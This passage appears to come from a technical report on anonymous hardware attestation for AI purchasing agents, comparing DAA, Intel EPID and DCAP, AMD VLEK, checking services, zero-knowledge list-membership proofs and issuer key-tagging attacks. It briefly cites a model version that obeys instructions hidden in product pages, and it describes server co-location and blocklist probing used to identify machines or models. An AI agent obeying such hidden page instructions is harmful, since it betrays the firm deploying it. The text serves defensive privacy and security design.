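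The firm can send the agent private details such as price limits as ordinary data after start-up, so they do not affect the measurements. The supplier then has no evidence about them, which is reasonable for a price limit but less so for instructions that could change how the agent behaves. The firm must also do without its fine-tuned model, and if it uses a published prompt, suppliers can study how its agent bargains.

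### Reporting only the result of a check

A firm that wants to keep using its own model can have the agent program compare the model's hash with the approved list. The quote then contains the list's version and the comparison result instead of the hash. This requires little additional trust from the supplier, which already relies on the same program to hash the weights correctly.

Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues describe the general method in *Confidential Computing Proofs*. A program that both sides can inspect reads a public claim and some private data, checks the claim, and requests a signed hardware report only if the claim is true. The report reveals nothing else about the data. On recent hardware, this method usually adds less than 10% to the running time, whereas a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof can take thousands of times as much work as the original computation. However,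 an undetected hardware fault that would make a cryptographic proof fail could produce a valid hardware report for a false claim.

This hides the model and prompt, but the hardware still puts the agent program's measurement in the quote, along with the clock and firmware number. A separate checking service can hide those too. The agent sends its full quote to the service, which checks it against published rules and returns a signed pass or fail for the agent to forward. Every firm's pass looks alike if the service leaves out serial numbers and exact times.

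The supplier also needs to know that the pass belongs to the agent it is communicating with. The agent can hash the supplier's nonce and the session value together with a random number, and put the result in its quote. The service copies this hash into the signed pass, and the agent gives the supplier the random number so it can recompute the hash. The service never sees the nonce or session value, so it can't use them to learn which supplier the agent is calling.

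The firm has to trust the service not to keep quotes or share them with suppliers. DAA hides the endorsement key from the service, but the service can still recognise the fine-tuned model each time. The service must also stay online, a drawback it shares with the Privacy CA. If the service runs in confidential hardware, the firm can check, before sending anything, that the service's code keeps no records. The service's own report identifies only the service's machine. Russinovich and colleagues put such reports at about 2,355 bytes for Intel SGX and 640 for AMD SEV-SNP, and a laptop verified them in 27 and 13 milliseconds, respectively.

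A TPM owner can also avoid sending a quote by creating a key that the TPM will use only while its registers hold particular values. If the issuer checks this condition at enrolment, a later DAA signature shows that the machine was in an approved state. But a software update changes the registers, so the owner needs a new key unless the condition lets a named authority approve new values.

### Property-based attestation

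Suppliers usually care more about what an agent's program does than which program it is. Property-based attestation lets a machine prove that its software has a property, such as refusing unlisted tools, without revealing the exact configuration. It was developed to protect privacy and to address other problems with exact hashes. A website can use exact hashes to shut out a particular vendor's operating system, and every verifier has to keep track of every update.

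Birkholz and colleagues suggest property-based attestation when the evidence is unique to one machine, but they do not explain how to combine it with DAA. Their draft expired in September 2026, during its working group's final review.

In one early protocol, a trusted party certifies that particular configurations have the property. The machine then proves that it has a certificate for its current configuration without revealing the configuration. The firm must let the trusted party inspect its software, and the supplier must trust that the inspection took place, because the certificate proves only that the party signed it. Duddu and colleagues describe a similar existing arrangement for test scores, a Hugging Face tool that lets a developer submit a model to a trusted certifier, which measures its performance and signs the results.

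Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008) removed the certifying party in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*. Their protocol builds on ring signatures, in which a signer names a group and proves that one of its members signed, without showing which. Here the group is a list of configurations that both sides agree have the property. Imamura points out, though, that somebody must still inspect the code to decide what belongs on the list.

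### Proving that a hidden hash is on a list

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the model's hash is on a published list without showing which entry it is. The usual method arranges the list as a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. With eight approved models, whose hashes are h₁ to h₈, it works as follows:

1. The publisher hashes the entries in pairs, so that h₅₆ = H(h₅ ‖ h₆), and likewise for h₁₂, h₃₄ and h₇₈.
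2. It hashes those results in pairs to get h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈, then hashes these two together. The final value is the root, which the publisher signs.
3. The firm's model is h₆. To connect it to the root, the firm needs only h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₋₄. Hashing h₅ with h₆ gives h₅₆, hashing that with h₇₈ gives h₅₋₈, and hashing h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈ gives the root.
4. The agent program picks a random number ρ and computes C = H(h₆ ‖ ρ). It puts C in the quote where the model's hash would otherwise go.
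5. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it knows a model hash, a random number and three neighbouring hashes that produce both C and the root.

The supplier sees C, the root and the proof. ρ changes each time, so C does too, and the supplier cannot use it to link the agent's visits. ρ also prevents the supplier from guessing the hash. Doubling the list adds only one hash to the calculation, so a list of 1,000 models needs ten neighbouring hashes.

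With this method, the firm does not have to trust any outside party with the model's hash. It relies on the proof system and the software that runs it. Russinovich and colleagues report that the simplest zero-knowledge proofs can be as small as 64 bytes and take less than a millisecond to check, while a proof about a large computation might be about 9 kilobytes and take 100 milliseconds to check.

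The supplier still relies on the agent program to compute C correctly. That program could also do the comparison itself, so the main benefit of the proof is that the program can stay small while separate software prepares proofs for any supplier's list. Hiding the agent program's own measurement is harder, because the agent would have to keep the whole quote secret and prove that the quote has a valid DAA signature and contains approved values.

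Proving a property of the model itself takes much more computation than proving that the model is on a list. Duddu and colleagues cite a system that proves how a logistic regression, a very simple model, was trained. One training pass over about 262,000 records, including generating the proof, took 72 seconds.

### Checking software that nobody may inspect

A firm may not want anyone to see its software, even to put it on an approved list. The design that Imamura published in October 2026 replaces the human inspector with two attested programs:

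1. A builder receives the private source code, hashes it and compiles it. It signs a report linking the source hash to the finished program's measurement.
2. An auditor receives the same source code and runs a chosen set of tests. It signs a report linking the source hash to the test settings and results.
3. The firm runs the program, which sends the verifier an ordinary quote.
4. The verifier checks that the measurement in the quote matches the builder's report, and that both reports give the same source hash and build settings.

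The builder and auditor programs must be open to inspection, or the verifier would have to trust whoever wrote them. The firm must trust the hardware to keep the firm's source code secret. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from current hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the two programs.

The prototype covers only the auditor's part. Inside an SGX enclave, it checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It then puts a hash of the results and the script's hash into a signed quote. For a language model, Imamura proposes giving the auditor the weights so that it can certify, for example, a score for resistance to prompt injection, but the prototype does not attempt this.

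A developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises verifiers to specify which tests they require. The audit can also miss libraries the program loads while running, since these can change without affecting its measurement. If the hardware maker withdraws approval of the platform that produced a report, the developer has to run the build or audit again.

The design protects the firm's source code better than its anonymity. The verifier still receives the source hash and the program's measurement, and both are unique to a firm that wrote its own agent. In the example with 60,000 machines, the furniture firm's machine would still be the only one that matches. To avoid this, the firm could have a checking service carry out step 4, or prove that its program is on a list of audited programs without revealing which one it is.

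### When an approved version turns out to be unsafe

Suppliers have good reason to prefer exact hashes. If researchers discover that one compressed version of an approved model obeys instructions hidden in product pages, a supplier that sees exact hashes can refuse that version within minutes. If it were told only that the model is "approved", it would keep accepting that version until somebody changed the approved list.

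The publisher can reduce this delay by issuing a new list every day, and the supplier can refuse proofs based on older lists. Removing a model changes the root of the Merkle tree, so agents running that model can no longer produce a valid proof. A checking service can apply a new rule to the next quote it receives. In both cases, though, the supplier depends on another organisation, which may act more slowly or less cautiously than the supplier would like.

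The supplier could instead issue its own blocklist and require agents to prove that their hidden hash is not on it. If the list is in numerical order, an agent can do this by proving that its hash falls between two neighbouring entries. But a dishonest supplier could use blocklists to identify the firm's model. It could block half of the approved models, see whether the agent still passes, and then repeat the test with half of the remaining candidates. With 1,000 approved models, ten tests on one connection would be enough. The agent should accept only public blocklists that are the same for everyone, and limit how often it answers new ones.

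The supplier may also want to know which of last month's orders came from the unsafe model. If the agent used hidden membership, the firm can keep the random number used to compute each C and later reveal which model the agent used, but the supplier depends on the firm's cooperation. It is simpler for the agent to prove only that its model is approved while it compares prices, and to disclose the exact hash when it places an order. The order already carries the firm's name and address, and the hash does not link it to earlier enquiries, which did not contain the hash.

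## Anonymous proofs from confidential-computing hardware

DAA needs a device that holds a DAA key, such as a TPM. The furniture firm's agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the processors that run these machines sign quotes with ordinary keys. To check such a signature, a supplier needs a certificate that identifies the hardware, so the supplier can recognise the machine even when the agent hides its model's hash.

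### What identifies the hardware

Intel's current attestation system is Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Proof of Cloud* how it works for TDX. Each processor contains a secret from which Intel's software derives a provisioning certification key (PCK), and Intel issues a certificate for that key. A quoting enclave, which is a program in protected memory, generates a separate attestation key. A second enclave signs a hash of the attestation key with the PCK. The quoting enclave then signs quotes with the attestation key. A supplier follows the signatures from the quote to the PCK certificate and then to Intel.

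In Intel's (2020) certificate format, every PCK certificate must contain a platform provisioning ID (PPID), a 16-byte number unique to one processor, or to one server if several processors work as a unit. A firmware update gives the machine a new PCK and certificate, but the PPID stays the same.

Rezabek and colleagues point out that every virtual machine on a server can read the server's PPID, which creates a security risk as well as a privacy one. An attacker who wants to spy on the firm's agent through a side channel first needs a virtual machine on the same server. The attacker can rent virtual machines and compare their PPIDs with the one in the agent's certificate to tell when one is on the right server. Chen, Zhang and Lai (2019) warn in *OPERA* that customers of public clouds could use PCK certificates in this way.

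The PPID identifies the server, not the firm using it. If 30 customers share the server, the PPID alone narrows the firm down to one of those 30. The agent will report a different PPID if the cloud company restarts its virtual machine on another server, but an agent that runs on one server for weeks shows every supplier the same PPID.

An AMD processor signs its reports with a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), the chip derives this key from its own secret and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode. AMD certifies the key, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's certificate chain lets a remote verifier independently confirm what is running.

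The report also has a 64-byte field, CHIP_ID, for the chip's unique number. The platform can mask this field, but that does not make a VCEK signature anonymous. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) shows that the VCEK certificate also contains a hardware identifier. Another field, REPORT_ID, identifies the running virtual machine, so it can link the reports that machine makes until its next launch.

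An AMD report can identify the firm directly. A customer can sign a description of the virtual machine it expects, and the processor then launches only a machine that matches it. The report then includes a hash of the customer's public key, and Powell lists that hash as identifying the owner. To avoid this, the furniture firm should leave the option off or use a description signed by the publisher of a shared image.

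Each NVIDIA GPU with a protected mode has its own signing key and a certificate that NVIDIA issues for that device. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report in the caller-supplied field of the TDX quote, so one signature covers both. This prevents anyone from combining reports from different machines, but the supplier receives the GPU's identity along with the processor's. To avoid disclosing the GPU's identity, the measured agent program could check the GPU's report itself and put only the result in the quote.

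A cloud company may also provide a virtual TPM, software that acts as a TPM for one virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues describe virtual TPMs whose endorsement keys the cloud company certifies, and note that the certificates reveal the region and zone. The virtual TPM's state moves with the virtual machine, so its endorsement key can still identify the agent on another server, where the PPID or CHIP_ID would be different. This makes the endorsement key the most revealing of these identifiers for a deployer who wants to stay anonymous.

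### How Intel's EPID hid the machine

Before DCAP, SGX machines used EPID, the only close relative of DAA to be widely deployed in data-centre processors. Intel says it built its original attestation service on a DAA scheme to protect users' privacy.

Intel put machines with the same processor type and firmware level into one group, and one public key verified the signatures of the whole group. Chen and colleagues cite Intel documentation that gives each group millions of members. A machine joined its group and signed as follows:

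1. The machine sent Intel its PPID and firmware level. Intel chose a group and returned the group's public key.
2. An Intel-signed enclave picked a random member key. Intel certified this key blindly, as a DAA issuer does, and the enclave stored it on disk in encrypted form.
3. When an application's enclave needed a quote, it passed its measurement and up to 64 bytes of data to Intel's quoting enclave, which signed them with the member key.
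4. The quoting enclave encrypted the quote so that only Intel could read it.
5. The company that wanted to check the quote forwarded it to Intel's attestation service, which verified it and returned a signed result.

The quoting enclave did the job that the TPM does in DAA, with the member key as its secret. In Intel's general description of EPID, anyone with the group's public key can check a signature, but in SGX only Intel could do so because of the encryption in step 4.

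Intel therefore saw every quote. It could not tell from the signature which machine had signed, but according to Chen and colleagues, it did learn which company was checking, which program that company was running, who had signed the program, and the 64 bytes of data. If the furniture supplier had used this service, Intel would have known how often it checked its customers' agents and which software they ran.

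Swami (2017), in *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*, found further weaknesses in how the enclaves used EPID. Companies had to accept Intel's results and could not check them, so a false result could have let an impostor pose as a genuine enclave. Machines also sent Intel an encrypted backup of their member keys. The backup's encryption key came from two secrets in the processor, one that Intel keeps and one that it claims not to keep. Swami could not establish how the factory creates the second secret, and recommended assuming that Intel knows the member keys. If Intel did know them, it could have recognised each machine's signatures, just as anyone who learns a TPM's DAA secret can recognise that TPM's signatures.

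Swami also argues that SGX signatures were never unlinkable, because the basename always began with 16 bytes that identified the company requesting the quote. That seems too strong. Those bytes didn't identify the machine, and if the rest of the basename is random, the basename's hash changes completely each time, and so does the pseudonym.

Intel has since withdrawn EPID and now lists DCAP, which uses ordinary signatures, as the only attestation method for SGX. DCAP reveals less to Intel, because a data centre can use Intel's software to store its machines' certificates locally, and verifiers can check quotes without involving Intel each time. But it reveals more to verifiers, because every verifier now needs the certificate that contains the PPID.

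Anonymity has also received little attention in standards work. Sardar, Fossati and Frost observe in *SoK* that the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture cannot express anonymous schemes such as EPID. Birkholz and colleagues try to add DAA to that architecture in their draft.

### Sending the quote to a checking service

The checking service that hides the agent's software from the supplier can also hide the chip's identity. The agent sends the service its quote and hardware certificates, and the service checks that the certificates trace back to Intel or AMD. The service then returns a signed result that omits both the chip's identity and the measurements, and the agent forwards it to the supplier.

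Such services exist as products. Sardar and colleagues include Microsoft's attestation service in their survey, and *TrustMee* (2026) cites Google's documentation of the tokens that its Confidential Space service issues. But a signed token that includes a cloud account, a machine name or a chip number still identifies the firm or its machine as clearly as the original quote would. Before relying on a product, the firm should check which facts its tokens contain.

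The service that checks the quotes also has to be independent of whoever runs the machine. Chen and colleagues point out that a data-centre operator who checks its own quotes could run programs on machines without SGX and still report a pass. A supplier that accepts the cloud company's own results is therefore trusting the company rather than the hardware.

A patent document, *Using A Trusted Execution Environment As A Trusted Third Party Providing Privacy*, proposes running the service in protected memory. The service checks a key that identifies the machine and issues an anonymous certificate that follows the verifier's policy. The machine tells the service which verifier it wants to contact, so the firm would need to be sure the service's code keeps no record. The earlier design avoids this problem by giving the service only a disguised hash of the supplier's nonce.

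Someone watching the network could still notice that the agent contacted the service just before calling the supplier. Russinovich and colleagues suggest using Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that sends requests through a relay so that the service does not see the sender's address.

The time this takes depends mainly on the network. Chen and colleagues sent quotes to Intel's former service from a laptop on Wi-Fi and waited an average of 195 milliseconds for each result. At that speed, an agent approaching 50 suppliers would wait about ten seconds in total.

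### Using one signing key for a whole cloud

AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative to the VCEK, called the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK). Glaze explains that it comes from a secret that AMD shares with the cloud company. Each chip receives the encrypted key, which its security processor decrypts and stores. The key's certificate identifies the cloud company instead of the chip.

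The purchasing agent requests a report as usual, and the processor signs it with the VLEK. The supplier checks the signature and learns which cloud company the machine belongs to. The agent's network address usually reveals this already.

A supplier may even want to know which cloud company runs the machine, because current processors do not protect against someone who tampers with the memory connections. Rezabek and colleagues argue that such attacks are much less likely in a reputable company's data centre, since the company would lose more than it could gain. An ordinary hardware quote contains no evidence of where the machine is, so their system for Intel machines combines a TDX quote with a TPM quote whose certificate comes from the cloud company.

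Changing the signing key does not by itself make the report anonymous. A report signed with a VLEK can still contain the chip's number in CHIP_ID unless the platform masks it through a separate setting. The report also contains REPORT_ID, so if the agent contacts two hinge suppliers without restarting, they can compare REPORT_IDs and discover that they dealt with the same virtual machine. The firm could start a new virtual machine for each supplier, but at about 18 seconds per start (Bodea and colleagues' figure), this would add about 15 minutes to a morning of 50 enquiries.

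Sharing a key between chips also brings back the problem Camenisch identified with giving every TPM the same key, although a leaked VLEK affects only one cloud company.

AMD's current products support the VLEK, and AMD's certificate service provides VLEK certificates at a separate address. A firm can use the VLEK only if its cloud company has loaded the key. The VLEK needs no extra cryptography, so the report takes about as long to make and check as any other AMD report. Intel's certificate format has no equivalent option, because the PPID is mandatory.

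### Proving in zero knowledge that the quote is valid

The agent could instead keep the quote secret and prove that it has a valid one. Intel's root and intermediate certificates are the same for many machines, so the supplier can see those. The agent has to hide the PCK certificate and everything below it. For a TDX machine, the procedure would be:

1. The agent obtains an ordinary quote whose caller-supplied field contains a hash of the supplier's nonce and the session value.
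2. A proving program inside the virtual machine takes the quote, the PCK certificate and the signed attestation key as private inputs.
3. It proves that three hidden signatures are valid: Intel's on the PCK certificate, the PCK's on the attestation key, and the attestation key's on the quote.
4. The same proof shows that the certificate is still in force, that the measurements are on the approved list, and that the quote contains the right hash.
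5. The supplier checks the proof using Intel's public key, the approved list's root, the nonce and the session value.

The supplier learns that some genuine Intel machine is running approved software on this connection. No outside service sees the quote. The method also hides the clock times, version numbers and measurements that DAA leaves visible.

Its main drawback is how long the proof takes to produce. Russinovich and colleagues discuss a system that proves in zero knowledge that someone has a valid chain of web certificates, which use the same general format as Intel's. The proof needed about 3 million equations, and they estimate that more recent proof systems would take one to two minutes. At that rate, 50 proofs would take 50 to 100 minutes, not including the time to prove the extra signatures on the quote and its attestation key.

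The firm could do most of this work in advance. The agent would generate 50 signing keys overnight, obtain a quote for each key, with its hash in the caller-supplied field, and prepare a proof for each quote. In the morning it would use a different key to sign each supplier's nonce and session value. Each supplier would have to accept a quote that was several hours old, and rely on the approved software to keep the keys inside the machine and stop using them if anything changed.

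A faster rented machine would have to process the secret inputs to produce the proofs, so its operator may see them. The poster *Evaluation of zk-SNARKs inside TEEs* (2025) notes this risk and proposes running the prover in protected hardware, which the agent's own virtual machine already provides.

Existing prototypes solve the related problem of proving that an attestation was checked correctly. To avoid an expensive calculation on the Ethereum blockchain, *Leverage Zero Knowledge in SGX Remote Attestation* describes checking a DCAP quote in RISC Zero's zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and produces a proof that it ran correctly. TikTok describes a project that proves an attestation service did its checks properly, so that users don't have to trust the service. Both could serve as a starting point, but neither is designed to hide which machine produced the quote.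 Rezabek and colleagues propose a proof that a machine belongs to an approved cloud without naming the cloud, but they have not built it.

The supplier also can't use the proof to count visits from one machine. Adding a hash of the PPID and the supplier's name would create a repeatable pseudonym. But Intel, the cloud company and every other customer on the server know the PPID and could calculate the same pseudonym, so a safe one needs a secret that only the machine has.

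### Enrolling with a DAA issuer

The agent can have such a secret if a DAA issuer accepts an ordinary quote at enrolment. Chen and colleagues built a system of this kind, OPERA, for SGX. Adapted to the firm's confidential virtual machine, it would work as follows:

1. A measured program in the virtual machine generates a DAA secret and the matching public key.
2. The issuer sends a nonce. The program obtains an ordinary quote with a hash of the nonce and public key in the caller-supplied field, and sends it to the issuer with the hardware certificates.
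3. The issuer checks the certificates and confirms that the program is one that will keep the secret inside the machine. It then signs the secret blindly.
4. When the agent calls a supplier, the program makes a DAA signature on the nonce, the session value and a statement about the model.
5. The supplier checks the signature with the issuer's public key.

The agent cannot send the supplier its ordinary quote in step 4, because that quote would identify the chip. The supplier instead trusts that the measured program describes the model accurately and that the issuer has approved that program. In OPERA, the signing program is separate from the applications it attests. Omega, the system by Bodea and colleagues, already has measuring software that the agents cannot alter, and that software would be a sensible place to keep the secret.

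OPERA's issuer is itself an enclave with public source code. It creates its issuing key inside protected memory and publishes a certificate containing Intel's confirmation of the code the issuer is running. Suppliers can therefore check that the issuer follows the published rules, and the firm can check that the issuer doesn't keep enrolment records. The certificate lasts a short period, such as a day, after which the issuer has to prove again that its hardware is up to date.

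The signing program also has its machine rechecked regularly and includes the time of the last check in each signature. An exact time could identify the machine, so Chen and colleagues round it to the day if the checks are daily.

They tested OPERA on a Dell laptop with an Intel Core i7 processor:

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Setting up the signing program, including enrolment | 397 milliseconds |
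| Rechecking the machine | 376 milliseconds |
| Making an anonymous quote | 5.2 milliseconds |
| Checking an anonymous quote | 13.8 milliseconds |
| Making a quote and having Intel's service check it | 204 milliseconds |

The laptop could make 193 anonymous quotes a second on one processor core, compared with 118 using Intel's quoting enclave. The tests used empty lists of banned machines, and making quotes would be slower if the issuer had banned any. An automated prover confirmed that data sent to an attested enclave stays secret from an attacker. The argument for anonymity is informal and relies on the machine using network proxies to hide its address.

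OPERA used EPID for its signatures and Intel's EPID service for enrolment, so it would now need changes. Chen and colleagues sketched a version in which the signing program sends its DCAP quote and PCK certificate to the issuer, which checks them without storing them. They also saw no major obstacle to supporting AMD's hardware, but lacked the software to try it.

In *CCxTrust*, Shang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built something similar to the enrolment step on an AMD server. One authority registers the confidential-computing hardware and also acts as the Privacy CA for the TPMs, so verifiers no longer need to follow AMD's certificate chain. The system's main aim is to give users control over whom they trust, and it does not issue DAA credentials.

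Enrolment is harder to police on rented machines than on computers with their own TPMs. If the issuer allows one credential per PPID, the first customer to enrol on a server shuts out the other 29. If it allows 30, a dishonest customer could enrol 30 times and get 30 times the usual allowance of enquiries. The issuer could also ask for the virtual TPM's certificate, which belongs to a single virtual machine. A customer could still get more credentials by renting more virtual machines, but would have to pay for each one.

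The program also has to save the secret before the virtual machine shuts down. It could encrypt the secret with a key that only the same software on the same chip can derive, but the cloud company might restart the virtual machine on another server. The agent would then have to enrol again, with the timing risk that repeated enrolment brings.

### Choosing between the four methods

The next table shows who learns the identity of the machine, the cloud and the deployer from each method. It leaves out the cloud company, which knows all three, and anything the supplier learns from the agent's network address or from an order.

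| Method | Machine | Cloud | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking service | The service | The service, and the supplier if the result includes it | The service, if the firm has an account |
| VLEK | Nobody, if the platform masks CHIP_ID | The supplier | Nobody |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| DAA issuer | The issuer, at enrolment | The issuer, probably from the network address | The issuer, if the firm has an account |

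The table assumes that the firm has kept its own software and keys out of the evidence.

All four methods depend on the processor maker and on the software that measures the model. They differ in what else somebody has to trust, and in how much work they require:

| Method | Also requires trust in | Cost | Available as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking service | The service, to check honestly and not share quotes | About 195 milliseconds per check with Intel's former service | A product; the patent's anonymous version is a proposal |
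| VLEK | The cloud company, and every chip that holds the key | No extra work; about 13 milliseconds to check an AMD report | A product, if the cloud company offers it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | Estimated at one to two minutes for a certificate chain alone | Prototypes for checking quotes; a proposal for anonymity |
| DAA issuer | The issuer, to enrol only genuine machines | 397 milliseconds to set up, then about 5 to sign and 14 to check | A prototype for SGX; a proposal for DCAP and confidential virtual machines |

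For a firm that wants to start now, the most practical choice is a checking service whose results don't identify the machine or the account. On AMD hardware, the firm can combine the service with a VLEK. The service then receives the cloud company's identity and a REPORT_ID that lasts until the next launch, but not the chip's identity, and the supplier sees only the service's result. On Intel hardware, the service must receive the PPID.

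A DAA issuer becomes more attractive when an agent contacts many suppliers, because the agent does not need an outside service for each call. A checking service could limit enquiries as DAA does by calculating a pseudonym from the machine's identifier, the supplier's basename and the service's own secret key. But the agent would have to tell the service the basename, which would reveal which supplier each machine was calling.

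## Deciding which issuer to trust

If the furniture firm chooses DAA, it needs an issuer that suppliers will accept. A supplier trusts the issuer to give credentials only to genuine machines, while the firm trusts it not to help anyone identify the agent. An issuer can betray either of them without the other noticing.

### What a dishonest issuer can and cannot do

An issuer can certify hardware that does not exist by signing a secret that someone generated in ordinary software. The resulting signatures look just like those from a real TPM. The issuer can also make per-machine limits useless. Smyth and colleagues note that a dishonest issuer could supply a new credential for every signature, so that no two signatures link. If a supplier allows each machine 20 enquiries a day, a customer with 1,000 false credentials can make 20,000 a day.

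Suppliers would find this hard to detect. *Trollthrottle* (2020), which uses a form of DAA to limit how often anonymous users can comment on websites, has the same problem with invented users, and concludes that someone other than the issuer must check who the members are. An auditor could compare an issuer's enrolment records with the manufacturers' certificates, but a dishonest issuer would leave the false credentials out of its records. OPERA's approach is stronger because its issuer is an attested program with public code, so anyone can check its admission rules.

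An issuer can also refuse an honest firm, which matters most when suppliers accept only one issuer. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) addresses this problem in its 2024 architecture for Privacy Pass, a system that lets websites accept anonymous tokens from visitors whom someone else has checked. It advises issuers to accept several kinds of evidence, so that they don't exclude people over their choice of hardware or software. But a token then proves no more than the weakest kind of evidence the issuer accepts.

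Finally, an issuer can log each machine's endorsement key and enrolment time. It should not be able to match that log to signatures, because DAA has no opening key. The issuer also cannot produce signatures that link to those of an honest machine. But the log is harmless only if many machines are enrolled under the same issuer public key.

### The issuer's role in the IETF draft

Birkholz and colleagues describe DAA in terms of the IETF's standard roles for attestation. A verifier checks a machine's evidence, a relying party acts on the result, and an endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware. The issuer's role changes over time:

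- At enrolment, the issuer is both verifier and relying party. It checks the machine's evidence, including the manufacturer's endorsement, and decides whether to grant a credential.
- When the machine later signs, the issuer is an endorser. It vouches for a whole group of machines by certifying the group's public key, which replaces the certificate for a single machine.

The supplier never sees the manufacturer's endorsement and has to trust that the issuer checked it. The issuer can be a separate service or the manufacturer itself.

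The draft requires an issuer to use one key pair for all the machines in a group. The group must be large enough for anonymity, but the draft does not otherwise specify how to define it and gives machines no way to check its size. Randomising the credential hides a machine only within its group, and a dishonest issuer could create a group of one.

### Rudolph's observation

Rudolph (2007) pointed out in *Covert Identity Information in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* that if an issuer uses different keys for different machines, every signature reveals which set its machine belongs to. This is because a supplier needs the public key that the issuer used for the credential to check a signature.

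The original design makes this easy. As Leung, Chen and Mitchell explain in *On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, an outside authority certifies the issuer's long-term key, and the issuer itself certifies the shorter-term keys it uses to sign credentials. Each TPM derives its secret partly from the long-term key, so it can keep that secret when the issuer replaces a short-term key. But the design doesn't limit how many short-term keys the issuer can create.

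Suppose an issuer has enrolled 30,000 machines and divides them evenly among its keys. Identifying one machine takes log₂ 30,000 = 14.9 bits of information:

| Issuer's public keys | Machines per key | Bits the key reveals | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0 | 14.9 |
| 300 | 100 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 14.9 | 0 |

With 300 keys, any hardware or software facts in the quote narrow the group of 100 machines further. With 30,000 keys, each machine has its own, so the key works like a serial number. Suppliers can use it to match their records without the issuer's help, and the issuer can use it to look up the machine's endorsement key.

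An issuer could end up in the situation shown in the middle row without intending harm. If it replaced its key every day for security and enrolled 100 machines a day, it would have 300 keys after 300 days.

### How practical is the attack?

Leung and colleagues doubt that an issuer could track large numbers of machines by using a different key for each one. The issuer would have to create all the keys and send them to every colluding verifier. For the RSA scheme, they calculate that each key takes at least 160 modular exponentiations and possibly 960. An honest verifier that recorded issuer keys would also soon notice that one issuer had thousands.

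The argument about overhead is weaker now. A pairing-based key takes only two exponentiations and a short proof, and sending 30,000 keys is a small job for a web service. Overhead still matters if the agent does not tell the supplier which key to use, because the supplier then has to try the keys one by one. At the 73.7 milliseconds per signature that Akama and colleagues measured, trying 30,000 keys would take up to 37 minutes on one processor core.

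Leung and colleagues accept that tracking one chosen customer is much easier, because the issuer needs only two keys, one for the furniture firm and one for the other 29,999 machines. The firm would not notice, but a supplier might see that one key is hardly ever used, especially if it can count pseudonyms.

They consider three kinds of remedy:

- **Outside certification.** An outside authority certifies every key the issuer uses. The firm then has to trust this authority not to certify too many.
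- **An auditor.** Machines report which issuer key they received, and an auditor publishes the totals. In their example, one key has 2,000 machines and another has ten. If machines identify themselves by endorsement key, the auditor learns who they are. If they use DAA signatures instead, a dishonest issuer can inflate the count with false credentials.
- **Comparison.** Customers compare the keys they received.

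Comparing keys with other customers is an effective check. If the issuer has given a special key only to the firm, comparing with any other real customer exposes it. If the issuer has divided the machines evenly among 300 keys, two randomly chosen customers have different keys more than 99% of the time. An even split between two keys is harder to spot, but it reveals only one bit of information, and if the firm compared with ten other customers, all the keys would match only about once in 1,000 times.

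### Publishing the issuer's keys

More recent proposals automate the comparison. *Key Consistency and Discovery* (Davidson, Finkel and colleagues, 2023) surveys several ways to do this for Privacy Pass and similar systems. Customers can get the key from a shared cache, or from several caches that different organisations run. They can also ask the issuer for its key through an anonymising network such as Tor and check that the answer matches.

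Asking for the issuer's key anonymously works because the issuer doesn't know whom it is answering. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) uses this method in a system similar to DAA, and has users fetch the key repeatedly to check that it does not change before its announced expiry date. After enrolment, the furniture firm should use its credential only if it is valid under the key it fetched anonymously, because the issuer knows which machine is enrolling and could sign that machine's credential with a special key.

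The issuer can also publish its keys in an append-only log, which anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed. *Speranza* (2023) describes one such log design that can support billions of users, and WhatsApp uses an implementation of it for its users' encryption keys. A dishonest operator might still show one customer a different log. *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) describes a design in which users request the log's signed summary anonymously, so the operator would have to pick out its target's request from millions of others.

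Publishing keys helps only if somebody checks the log. Davidson and colleagues note that most software that accepts web certificates does so without checking their log receipts. In 2023, they knew of no general-purpose log for such keys. A log also shows how many keys an issuer has, but not how many machines use each one. An issuer could openly publish two keys and use one only for the furniture firm. Customers therefore also need a limit on the number of active keys and a minimum lifetime for each.

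### What Smyth, Ryan and Chen found

Rudolph's attack uses the issuer's key. In the original scheme, an issuer and a verifier could also collude by sharing a basename, which gave a machine the same pseudonym at enrolment and at signing. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2008) described the collusion attack in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*.

A 2015 analysis showed that an eavesdropper could identify a machine in the same way without help from the issuer or verifier. This works only if the eavesdropper sees which machine is enrolling, the issuer and verifier share a basename, and the machine agrees to use it with both. Encrypting the enrolment messages stops the eavesdropper but not a colluding issuer and verifier.

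The repair stops both by making the two pseudonyms differ. It changes only the host's software, so the owners of the estimated 500 million computers with the older TPMs did not need new chips. An issuer and verifier can still compare the times in their logs.

Smyth and colleagues also examined issuers with several groups. In the RSA scheme, a machine has the same secret in all of an issuer's groups, so its pseudonym for a given basename is the same in each group. This lets an issuer replace its signing key and still keep out banned machines. An issuer that prefers more privacy can have machines hash the group's public key together with the basename, so that their pseudonyms differ between groups.

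A machine's pseudonyms from different issuers do not match, because the secrets differ. A supplier that accepts six issuers could mistake one machine for six customers and give it six times the normal allowance.

### When the TPM itself leaks the identity

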